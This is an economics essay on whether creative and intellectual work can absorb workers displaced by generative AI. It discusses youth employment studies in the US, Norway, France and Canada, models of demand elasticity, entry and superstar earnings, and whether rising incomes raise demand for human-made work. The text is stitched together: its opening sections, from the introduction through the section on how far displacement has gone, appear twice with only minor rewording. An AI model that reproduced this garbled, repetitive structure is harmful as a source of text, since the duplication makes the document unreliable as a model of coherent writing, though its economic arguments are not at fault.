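# Can creative and intellectual work absorb workers displaced by AI?

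## What it would take for creative work to absorb displaced workers

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have taken on a growing part of routine office work, such as drafting letters, summarising documents and answering customers. People who fear for their jobs often hear that they should move into work that needs imagination and judgement, such as writing, design, music, research or journalism. This may be good advice for one bookkeeper, but it may not work for a few million people at once, because they would all need buyers for their work.

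People were advising workers to move into creative work before ChatGPT. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs faced a high risk of computerisation and concluded that workers would need creative and social skills to stay ahead. Frey and Osborne thought creative work was hard to automate because nobody could state what makes a work good precisely enough for a programmer to encode it. *Creativity vs. Robots* (2015), which they wrote with Hasan Bakhshi, estimated that 86% of US workers in highly creative jobs faced low or no risk of automation. Richard Florida had argued more hopefully in *The Rise of the Creative Class* (2002) that economic growth comes from creativity and everyone has some, so societies should make more jobs creative.

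Frey and Osborne's reason is less convincing now. As the economists Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement*, older software could only follow rules that people had spelled out, whereas modern AI learns from examples and so picks up skills that nobody can put into rules. By late 2026, AI produces articles, illustrations, songs with vocals, short films and research summaries, at prices that were already very low a year earlier. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, it charged ten dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of output, so a novel-length text of about 100,000 words cost a little over a dollar, not counting any tokens the model used for reasoning. An image from the company's image model cost between about two and twenty cents.

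A better argument for the advice is that new occupations keep appearing. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognise the job of web designer before 1990 or that of social media manager before 2005, and they reject the idea that there is a limited amount of new expertise to master. But they also write that new expertise typically goes to different workers from those whose old expertise has lost its value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

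Some evidence also suggests that employers want creativity more than they used to. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese job advertisements have shifted towards broad skills such as creativity and problem-solving. However, design, a highly creative occupation, appeared less often in the same advertisements. Demand for creativity in other jobs, such as sales management, does not create jobs for designers.

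### Definitions and four conditions

The size of the creative workforce depends on who is counted. Florida's creative class includes scientists, engineers, managers and lawyers, and made up roughly 30% of employed Americans. That definition is too broad here, because a clerk who becomes a manager has not followed the advice to move into creative or intellectual work. Here, creative work means paid work whose product is an original text, image, design, performance, recording or film. Intellectual work means paid work whose product is knowledge or argument, such as research and journalism. A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job, or the prospect of one, because a machine now does the work.

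An occupation absorbs displaced workers when it employs them at pay they can live on, so employment growth alone is not enough to show absorption. Autor and Thompson compare two US clerical jobs over four decades of computerisation. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. Scanners and stock software had taken over the skilled part of the inventory job, so many more people could do what remained. The growth in inventory jobs counts as absorption only if workers could still live on the lower wage.

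The same distinction applies to illustrators or reporters, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Average pay in a field is the money that reaches the people in it, divided by their number:

$$\text{average pay} = \frac{S \times h}{N}$$

Here S is what buyers spend on the field's work, h is the share of that spending that reaches the people who do the work, and N is the number of those people. Absorbing displaced workers raises N. Four conditions must then hold for both the newcomers and the existing workers to make a living.

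Total spending on creative work has to grow. Cheaper production increases spending only if people buy enough more to offset the lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If prices fall by 10% and people buy 5% more, spending drops by about 5.5%. Growth should therefore be measured by inflation-adjusted industry revenue. The number of works published is a misleading measure because it can rise while revenue falls.

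Human creators also have to keep enough of what buyers spend, some of which goes to AI companies, platforms, and sellers of AI-made works. If spending on illustration rises by half while illustrators' share falls from 60% to 40%, illustrators as a group earn the same as before, and each newcomer lowers their average earnings. One test is whether human-made works lose sales when AI-made works enter the same market, an effect known as crowding out.

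Averages also hide how unevenly the money is spread. If a hundred musicians share $4 million a year, they average $40,000 each, but if one star takes half, the other ninety-nine average about $20,000. In superstar markets, small differences in quality or fame produce very large differences in income. The way to detect one is to look at median earnings (what the person in the middle makes) and the share of income that goes to the top earners.

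Finally, newcomers must be able to get in. A field may generate plenty of income and distribute it fairly evenly, yet be closed to a 50-year-old claims processor without a portfolio or contacts. Records of where new entrants came from and what they earned in their first years would show whether displaced workers can enter. Easier entry also tends to lower pay, as it did for inventory clerks, and estimating the balance between the two requires economic models.

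### How far displacement has gone

Evidence on how many people need a new occupation is mixed, and much of it relies on a measure called AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose a payroll clerk's job has ten tasks. A language model could halve the time for four of them on its own, and for two more with extra software built around it. One widely used rating gives those two tasks half weight, so the clerk's exposure is 0.5. That score doesn't show whether the employer has bought the software, or whether the clerk has lost her job or is just processing more payrolls. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure measures in general for estimating what is technically feasible while leaving out the costs, laws and habits that determine how fast firms adopt new technology.

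*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched study, uses that rating. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through payroll records from ADP and found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three.

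Comparing those two changes, one in an affected group and one in a similar, less affected group, is called difference-in-differences. If both groups of young workers start at 100, the exposed group ends at 89 and the other at 110, a difference of 21 points. The exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, which is the figure Brynjolfsson and colleagues report first. The method isolates the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the groups had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 points to 9. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

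Two of the findings do suggest that AI contributed to the decline. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and did not appear in the same way where they use it as an aid. It was also smaller among older workers, and experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with everyone else.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the study's diagnosis of the American figures flawed when its headline estimate was still 16%. In Norway, Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found negative effects on young workers that were small and statistically insignificant. When they moved the assumed start of the AI period to an earlier date, the estimated effect for most age groups was larger than at the true date, so the decline is at least partly an older trend. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review Danish research that found effects smaller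 than 1%.

France looks more like the United States. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to *IA générative*, in Le Monde Informatique, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% below their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations by March 2026, and 7.5% below it in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer such hires a year in the exposed jobs. But departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Firms that lose fewer people have fewer posts to refill, so I would not attribute the whole drop in hiring to AI. The Banque de France also found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and the rest.

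## What it would take for creative work to absorb displaced workers

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have taken on a growing share of routine office work, such as drafting letters, summarising documents and answering customers. People who fear for their jobs often hear that they should move into work that needs imagination and judgement, such as writing, design, music, research or journalism. This may be good advice for one bookkeeper, but for it to work for a few million people at once, all of them would need to find buyers for their work.

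The advice that displaced workers should move into creative work predates ChatGPT. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs faced a high risk of computerisation, and concluded that workers would need creative and social skills to stay ahead. They thought creative work was hard to automate because nobody could state what makes a work good precisely enough for a programmer to encode it. *Creativity vs. Robots* (2015), which they wrote with Hasan Bakhshi, estimated that 86% of US workers in highly creative jobs faced low or no risk. In *The Rise of the Creative Class* (2002), Richard Florida had already argued, more hopefully, that economic growth comes from creativity, that everyone has some, and that societies should therefore make more jobs creative.

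Frey and Osborne's reason holds up less well now. As the economists Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement*, older software could only follow rules that people had spelled out, whereas modern AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that nobody can put into rules. As of late 2026, AI produces articles, illustrations, songs with vocals, short films and research summaries, and prices were already very low a year earlier. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, it charged ten dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of output. At that price, a novel-length text of about 100,000 words cost a little over a dollar, not counting the tokens the model used for reasoning. An image from the company's picture model cost between about two and twenty cents.

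A better argument for the advice is that new occupations keep appearing. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as an occupation before 1990 or social media manager before 2005, and they reject the idea that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. But they write that the workers who gain new expertise are typically not those whose old expertise has lost its value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

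There is also some evidence that employers want creativity more than they did. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese job advertisements have shifted towards broad skills such as creativity and problem-solving. But employers there asked less often for design. Firms can want more creativity in other jobs, such as sales management, without creating jobs for designers.

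### Definitions and four conditions

The number of creative jobs depends on how creative work is defined. Richard Florida's "creative class" included scientists, engineers, managers and lawyers, and made up roughly 30% of employed Americans. That definition is too broad here, because a clerk who becomes a manager has not moved into creative or intellectual work. In this section, creative work means paid work whose product is an original text, image, design, performance, recording or film. Intellectual work means paid work whose product is knowledge or argument, such as research and journalism. A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job, or the prospect of one, because a machine now does the work.

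An occupation absorbs displaced workers when it takes them in at pay they can live on, so employment growth alone does not show absorption. Autor and Thompson compare two US clerical jobs over four decades of computerisation. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. Scanners and stock software had taken over the skilled part of the inventory job, so many more people could do what remained. The growth in inventory jobs counts as absorption only if the lower wage was still enough to live on.

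The distinction applies equally to illustrators or reporters, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Average pay in a field is the money that reaches the people in it, divided by their number:

$$\text{average pay} = \frac{S \times h}{N}$$

S is what buyers spend on the field's work, h is the share of that spending that reaches the people who do the work, and N is the number of those people. Absorbing displaced workers raises N. Four conditions must hold for both the newcomers and the people already there to make a living.

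For creative work to absorb displaced workers, total spending on it has to grow. Cheaper production helps only if people buy enough more to outweigh the lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If prices fall by 10% and people buy 5% more, spending drops by about 5.5%. Inflation-adjusted industry revenue is therefore a better measure than the number of works published, which can rise sharply while revenue shrinks.

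Creative workers also have to keep enough of what buyers spend, some of which goes to AI companies, platforms, and sellers of AI-made works. If spending on illustration rises by half while illustrators' share falls from 60% to 40%, illustrators as a group earn the same as before, and every newcomer lowers their average income. Researchers can test for this by checking whether human-made works lose sales when AI-made works enter the same market, which economists call crowding out.

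Average earnings also hide how unevenly income is divided. If a hundred musicians share $4 million a year, they average $40,000 each, but if one star takes half, the other ninety-nine average about $20,000. Economists call this a superstar market when small differences in quality or fame produce very large differences in income. Researchers can identify one by looking at median earnings (what the person in the middle makes) and the share of income that goes to the top earners.

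Finally, newcomers have to be able to get in. A field can have plenty of money and share it fairly equally, yet be closed to a 50-year-old claims processor without a portfolio or contacts. Records of where new entrants came from and how much they earned in their first years would show whether displaced workers can get in and make a living. More entrants also push pay down, as the inventory clerks found, and economic models are needed to estimate by how much.

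### How far displacement has gone

Evidence on how many people need a new occupation is mixed, and much of it rests on estimates of AI exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose a language model could halve the time needed for four of a payroll clerk's ten tasks on its own, and for two more if somebody built extra software around it. One widely used rating counts those last two at half weight, which gives the clerk an exposure of 0.5. That number doesn't show whether the employer has bought the software, or whether the clerk has lost her job or just processes more payrolls. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure measures in general for estimating what is technically feasible and leaving out the costs, laws and habits that determine how fast firms adopt technology.

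*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses that rating and the records of ADP, a payroll company, to track employment among 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It finds no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three.

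Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected one. If both groups of young workers start at 100, the exposed group ends at 89 and the other at 110, a difference of 21 points. The exposed group is therefore 19% below the 110 it would have reached by keeping pace, and this is the figure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues put first. The method isolates the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together, which is doubtful here because they had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When the researchers allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 points to 9. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

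Two of their findings do suggest that AI played a part. The decline came mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and did not appear in the same way where they use it as an aid. The decline was also smaller among older workers, and experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with everyone else.

Other economists have interpreted the American figures differently or failed to find the pattern elsewhere. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when the study's headline number was still 16%. In Norway, Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found negative effects for young workers that were small and statistically insignificant. When they moved the assumed start of the AI period to an earlier date, the estimated "effect" for most age groups was larger than at the true date, so the decline is at least partly an older trend. Danish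 studies reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found effects below 1%.

France looks more like the United States. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to *IA générative*, in Le Monde Informatique, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% below their November 2022 level by March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% below it in the least exposed. That comes to about 75,000 fewer such hires a year in the exposed jobs. But departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Firms that lose fewer people have fewer posts to refill, so AI need not explain the whole drop in hiring. The Banque de France also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

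In Canada, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The agency later concluded that young people may find it harder to get a job but that AI is not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Economists at the Bank of Canada came closer to the American result, finding that unemployed people had more trouble getting into highly exposed jobs, while workers in those jobs lost or left them about as often as anyone else. However, their comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

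The harm researchers have found is mostly jobs that young people never got. Few clerks with twenty years' experience are looking for a second career because of AI so far, so the advice applies mainly to people in their early twenties who are looking for a first one. The occupations they might turn to are not obviously safer. The French researchers had a language model score each occupation's exposure to AI, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact, and the most exposed group included journalists, translators and interpreters as well as word-processing operators.

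### The scale of the move

Displacement could still grow a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), by economists at the French finance ministry, treats the net effect on jobs as uncertain but still urges the state to help affected workers change occupation. How much would creative work have to grow if, say, 5% of American workers had to move into it?

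The United States has about 160 million employed people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, which includes the self-employed, puts about 2% of them, a little over three million, in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations. This is a generous count of creative workers because it includes sports coaches and public relations staff. If 5% of the workforce, or eight million people, had to move into these occupations, the group would grow to about 11 million, three and a half times its present size. Scientists and social scientists make up roughly another 1% of the workforce, and if they are included, the combined group would still have to grow to about 2.7 times its present size. If only 1% of workers had to move, the arts and media group would need to grow by half to absorb them.

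For comparison, the number of inventory clerks grew 2.75-fold, but this took four decades and their wages fell. If arts and media jobs grew at the pace of the whole ADP sample, 6% in 43 months, they would take about 25 years to grow by half and about 77 years to grow 3.5-fold. Even that pace is an overestimate, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout.

Paying the newcomers would be as hard as finding places for them. At a modest $40,000 a year each, eight million newcomers would need $320 billion a year. If half of what buyers spend reaches the people who do the work, buyers would have to spend another $640 billion a year. That is $4,000 a year for every employed American, paid either directly, for books, concerts and subscriptions, or indirectly, through the prices of goods whose makers hire designers and copywriters.

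## Economic models of demand, entry and pay when content is cheap

Buyers will not spend another $640 billion a year on creative work just because millions of people need the income. Economists have built simple models of what might lead buyers to spend more, how many people would then enter the field, and who would end up with the money. The worked numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts, and are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

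### How much more people buy when prices fall

Suppose a designer needs ten hours to make a poster, and AI cuts this to one hour. Competition between designers then cuts the price to a tenth, so she still earns the same per hour. Whether designers as a group have more or less work depends on how many more posters people buy.

Let A be the factor by which AI cuts the hours per work, and e the price elasticity of demand. If e stays the same all the way down, people buy A^e times as many works. Each work takes 1/A of the old hours, so

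$$\frac{\text{human hours after}}{\text{human hours before}} = A^{e} \times \frac{1}{A} = A^{e-1}$$

With A = 10 and e = 0.8, people buy 6.3 times as many posters, but designers' total hours fall to 0.63 of the old level. With e = 1.3, people buy 20 times as many and the hours double. Hours rise if e is above 1 and fall if it is below. Because hourly pay stays the same, buyers' total spending changes by the same factor as hours.

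To take in 5% of American workers, total hours would have to grow 3.5-fold. That would require a demand elasticity (e) of about 1.5 if AI cuts the hours per work tenfold, and 2.8 if it cuts them twofold. The twofold cut may be more realistic, because a designer also talks to clients and makes corrections. If AI speeds up drafting tenfold but drafting is only half the job, the whole job still takes 55% of the old time, so hours per work fall by a factor (A) of only 1.8. Total hours then rise by 20% if e = 1.3 and fall by 11% if e = 0.8.

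Prices may also fall by less than costs do. If the price of a poster drops fivefold while the hours needed to make it drop tenfold, then at e = 1.3 buyers spend 62% more, yet designers work 19% fewer hours. The extra money per hour worked goes to the designers who still have work, or to the company that sells them the software. The formula assumes that a person still makes every work. When a shop owner types a description and prints the result, no designer works at all, however many posters the owner makes.

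History suggests that e, the elasticity of demand, changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. In each industry, automation first created jobs, because demand was highly elastic, and later destroyed them, because people had as much as they wanted. When cloth gets cheaper, a family with one change of clothes buys a lot more, but a family with full wardrobes does not. In his VoxEU summary, *Automation and jobs*, Bessen explains that the speed of productivity growth determines how fast employment changes, while the elasticity determines whether it rises or falls. Faster AI would therefore not turn a shrinking occupation into a growing one.

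Another reason to expect a low elasticity for anything people watch, read or listen to is that it takes time as well as money. Rushton points out in *S is for superstars* that time is the biggest cost of consuming any recorded work. Suppose a film costs $5 to rent and takes two hours, which the viewer values at $15 an hour. The full cost is $35. If the rental price falls tenfold to 50 cents, the full cost falls only to $30.50, or by 13%. Even if viewers respond strongly to the full cost, with an elasticity of 2, they watch only about 32% more films. The formula uses the elasticity with respect to the rental price, which is only about 0.12, and the hours of work that go into films fall to 13% of the old level.

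Music subscriptions are a more extreme case. A subscriber already pays nothing for one more song, so cheaper production cannot lower that price. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives 75,000 AI tracks a day, while listeners have as many waking hours as they had in 2016. At three minutes a track, one listener would need about 156 days without sleep to hear a single day's arrivals.

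Audiences' time is less of a limit on demand for work that businesses commission. A small shop that could not afford product photographs might order fifty if the price fell far enough, and each customer would look at them for only a few seconds. Demand for such work could well be elastic, as it was for cloth when most people had little of it. But these buyers can also most easily use AI without hiring anyone.

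### Entry when other jobs pay less

The demand formula does not account for the people who want to enter creative work. They compare it with their other options, and money is only part of the comparison because many people enjoy making things. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) notes that economists call this enjoyment psychic income and have tried to put a value on it.

Let R be the money that reaches creative workers in a year, N their number, w the pay in other jobs, and b the dollar value of the enjoyment. If anyone can enter, people keep coming until creative work is no better than the alternative:

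$$\frac{R}{N} + b = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{R}{w-b}$$

If R = $100 billion and b = $10,000, then 2.5 million people do creative work when other jobs pay $50,000, and they earn an average of $40,000. If AI pushes pay in other jobs down to $30,000, the number of creative workers doubles to 5 million and their average pay halves to $20,000. Official statistics would record a boom in creative employment even though buyers were spending no more than before.

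Average creative pay in this model is always w − b, so more spending brings in more people without raising their pay. The creative sector can therefore absorb newcomers at a good wage only while other jobs still pay well, which is when the fewest people need to move.

| Assumptions | Creative workers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Other jobs pay $50,000 | 2.5 million | $40,000 |
| Other jobs pay $30,000 | 5 million | $20,000 |
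| Other jobs pay $30,000, and spending rises by half | 7.5 million | $20,000 |
| Other jobs pay $30,000, and newcomers get no enjoyment from the work | 3.3 million | $30,000 |
| Other jobs pay $50,000, and spending rises by half | 3.75 million | $40,000 |

The model probably overstates how many people would enter creative work, because people who love the work are already doing it. A displaced insurance clerk may place no value on being a novelist, and if newcomers get no enjoyment from the work, creative employment grows by a third instead of doubling. The need for training, contacts and a portfolio slows entry further. These barriers protect the pay of existing creative workers by keeping displaced workers out.

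People may also enter because they overrate their chances. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that stars' incomes attract too many hopefuls, some of whom neglect the education that would have led to a good ordinary job. They wanted the government to limit artists' pay to make stardom less tempting. According to Adler, the economist Sherwin Rosen doubted that this overcrowding matters much in practice, because hopefuls learn their odds quickly and leave. But even if each person leaves quickly, many can be competing at once. If 500,000 people try each year and give up after two years, a million are competing at any moment.

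Rushton thinks the lottery leaves little room for policy. He expects that helping struggling artists would only draw more people in, much as people in poor countries keep moving to cities where most will not find the good jobs. The entry formula likewise implies that if every creative worker received $5,000 a year in aid, people would enter until market earnings fell by $5,000. This assumes that people respond freely to small differences in income, which a 45-year-old with a mortgage may not do.

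AI also lowers the cost of entry directly. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models this for software makers, whose users have a fixed amount of attention. In his formula, with B* as the number of producers that the market supports,

$$B^{*} = \frac{pA}{k} - z$$

Here A is the total attention available (not the productivity factor in the demand formula), p is the money a producer earns per unit of attention, k is the cost of entering, and z is the appeal of what people already use. Suppose users have a billion hours a year, each worth ten cents to producers, and ignore z. Producers then earn $100 million in total. If a product costs $50,000 to make, 2,000 producers enter, and each earns just enough to cover that cost. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, 20,000 producers enter and earn $5,000 each, so average profit is still zero. Doubling users' attention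 would double the number of producers and leave each of them no better off.

If entering takes only a year of somebody's time, k equals w − b and Catovic's formula becomes the entry formula. But cheaper tools can leave producers with too little work. A songwriter who can finish a song in a day instead of two weeks can live on far less money per song, but only if she sells many more songs. Otherwise she has a day's paid work every two weeks and needs another job. Many of Catovic's 20,000 producers would probably be in that position, so counting them as employed would be misleading.

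A flood of cheap works can also make good ones harder to find. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include this in a model where each buyer's benefit from a work is

$$\theta q - p - \beta \ln(1+\eta D)$$

Here q is the quality of the work, θ is the buyer's taste for quality, p is the price and D is the volume of AI-made content. The last term is the trouble that this volume causes, where β measures how much clutter bothers buyers and η scales the volume. It also affects people who buy only human-made work. A reader who values a $12 novel at $15 won't buy it if finding it takes more than $3 worth of her time. More AI content raises total welfare when β is low, but when β is high, the extra trouble of searching eventually outweighs the gains from lower prices and total welfare falls.

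Producers in the model differ in skill and choose how to work. AI can make anything up to a certain quality at almost no cost. People can exceed that quality, but their costs rise steeply as quality increases. The least skilled producers leave, the middle group uses AI, and the most skilled work by hand. Nobody makes works just above AI's limit, because the extra quality would not earn enough to justify the extra effort. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the middle-class hollow. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) also lets creators on a platform work by hand at a cost, use AI, or leave.

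Most displaced workers would start in the group that uses AI. It would be hard to earn a living there, because skill makes no difference to profit and competition drives prices down to AI's costs. The weakest part of Zhang and Zhang's model is the assumption that AI's quality limit is fixed. AI models improved a lot during 2026, and each rise in the limit would push more skilled people into the group that uses AI.

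Zhang and Zhang also simulated the transition with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. They tuned the simulation so that some creators would survive and others would not. The market collapsed because incomes fell faster than creators could learn new skills, then partly recovered. Creators who competed on technical execution failed, and those who moved towards meaning and intent survived. Because of the tuning, these results are not evidence of whether any creators would survive in practice.

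### Why a few people earn most of the money

The standard explanation of superstar markets comes from Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). Schulze, in *Superstars*, explains that it relies on two facts. People would rather have one excellent performance than several mediocre ones, so a slightly better artist can charge more. One recording can also serve any number of listeners, so the better artist can sell to more people. If a singer who is 10% better can charge 10% more and attract a 10% larger audience, she earns 21% more.

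Recordings can greatly expand a performer's audience. Rushton compares plumbers with violinists. The best plumber in town earns only somewhat more than the others because she can fix only one sink at a time. A famous violinist can sell the same recording to millions, and since listeners are giving up an evening either way, they might as well hear the best. An advantage worth ten cents to each listener is worth $5 million across 50 million listeners.

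Rosen's argument has limits. If several artists are equally good, competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, and the one who serves the whole market earns no more than she could elsewhere. Even a better artist can charge only for the difference in quality. Adler gives an example, based on work by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, in which two listeners each value one artist's work at $1 and another's at $2. When each artist can perform for only one listener, the better one earns $2. Once recording is free, she might try to sell to both at $1.50, but her rival could then win both by charging 25 cents. She has to drop her price to $1, so she still earns only $2, even though she is more talented and can now serve both listeners.

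Adler had offered a different explanation in a 1985 article, also called "Stardom and Talent". People enjoy an artist more the more they know about her work, and they learn by listening, reading about her and talking to friends who also know it. A popular artist gives them more to read and more people to talk to. If many artists are equally good and listeners start by picking at random, one artist will by chance gain a few more fans, other listeners will switch to her, and her lead will grow. Adler thinks the public then mistakes her success for proof of greater talent.

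The disagreement affects whether displaced workers can enter the market through talent and low prices. In Rosen's market, a newcomer as good as the star could win the star's audience by charging slightly less, but in Adler's this would fail because fans who switched would lose the company of other fans. AI would lower newcomers' production costs without solving that problem.

The economist Glenn MacDonald described how a performer's career might begin. Each performer gives good and bad performances, and audiences learn who is reliable only by watching. Seeing a newcomer is therefore a risk, so newcomers play to small crowds at low prices. Those who get bad reviews leave, and those who do well can charge more. On this account, low pay in the first years is normal, and people with savings or family support can get through those years more easily than someone who has just lost a job.

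Early tests of these theories were inconclusive, according to Schulze. William Hamlen measured the richness of 115 singers' voices and compared it with their record sales between 1955 and 1987. Singers with richer voices sold more records, but sales rose less than proportionally with richness, whereas Rosen's theory implies that they rise more than proportionally with quality. However, a rich voice is only part of what makes a pop singer good, and Schulze cites Bob Dylan as an example.

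Kee Chung and Raymond Cox studied gold records from 1958 to 1989. Among performers with at least one gold record, the share with i of them closely followed 1/(i(i+1)), so about half had one and about a sixth had two. Luck produces this pattern when each buyer is more likely to choose a record that others have already chosen. Schulze points out that differences in quality, combined with varied tastes, could produce it too.

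In an extension of Catovic's model, some attention becomes available in each period, and a product's chance of getting it depends on its quality and on its existing audience raised to a power α. If two products are equally good but one has ten times the audience, the more popular one gets ten times as much of the new attention when α is 1, and about 32 times as much when α is 1.5. Catovic cites figures showing that the top 1% of publishers that earn money on the US App Store take about 94% of the revenue, while nearly a quarter of all apps have fewer than 100 downloads. These figures fit his model, but they also fit Rosen's and Adler's.

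A simple model gives a sense of the median creator's income in such markets. If income is proportional to 1/rank, the second-ranked creator earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth earns a hundredth as much. If a million creators share $1 billion this way, the mean income is $1,000 and the median is about $139. The top creator earns about $69 million, and only about 1,700 people earn $40,000 or more. Buyers would have to spend about $288 billion to raise the median to $40,000 with the same relative distribution.

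If another million creators join and total spending stays the same, mean income halves to $500 and the median falls to about $66, while the top 10,000 creators' share of the money falls only from 68% to about 65%. The market does not absorb the newcomers, wherever they rank. If they all rank below the existing creators, they earn about $46 a year each, and the existing creators lose less than 5% of their income. If some newcomers rank higher, they displace existing creators.

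The 1/rank rule suits songs, books and videos, where anyone can publish and one work can reach everyone. It suits salaried designers and reporters less well, because their employers pay them for their time, however well each piece does. Measuring how steep the real distribution of earnings is requires records of what creative workers earn.

Arts incomes have become more unequal, according to Rushton, although the internet was supposed to make them less so. In "The Long Tail" (2004), Chris Anderson predicted that artists would be able to reach small, scattered audiences online and make a decent living. Rushton found this convincing at the time but now says it was wrong. People still want to know what everyone else is reading, and recommendation software gives the same suggestions to many users at once.

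### Will richer people buy more human-made work?

Optimists reply that AI would make people richer, and that richer people want different things. The argument starts with Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who studied the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as long to play today as it did two centuries ago, but musicians would leave for other work unless their pay kept up with wages elsewhere. So as factories become more productive, concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

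In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 90 make ten lamps a day each and ten give concerts. If machines make lamp workers ten times as productive and people want three times as many lamps, 27 workers can make them all. The other 73 could perform, teach or cook. Baumol saw rising costs as a problem for theatres and orchestras. Imas sees them as a positive feature in *What will be scarce?*, because spending and jobs move to the work that machines have not made cheap.

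Imas, an economist, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. He relies on research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. He adds that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

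A formula like the one for prices shows how much this could do for jobs. Let G be the factor by which average income grows, and η the percentage by which spending on human-made work rises when incomes rise by one percent. If pay in that work keeps up with average income, the number of jobs changes by

$$\frac{G^{\eta}}{G} = G^{\eta-1}$$

An η of 1.5 would mean that the richest fifth spends about nine times as much on such work as the poorest fifth. If creative workers' pay rose in line with average income, doubling that income would raise the number of jobs by 41% at this η. A 3.5-fold increase in jobs would require incomes to grow about twelvefold, which takes well over a century at 2% a year and about 26 years at 10%. If pay stood still, incomes would need to grow only 2.3-fold, but creative workers would fall far behind everybody else.

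The extra $640 billion of spending would be about 2% of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell for Forethought, puts US arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of GDP, with wages in the sector below 0.6%. The increase would therefore be large for the arts but small next to the historical fall in food's share of spending. The sector's figures understate current spending because they leave out designers and writers who work in other industries.

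Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, thinks the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he points to cases where automation has failed to replace people. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. Even though recordings of the best concerts ever given are almost free, bars still pay bad bands to play. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

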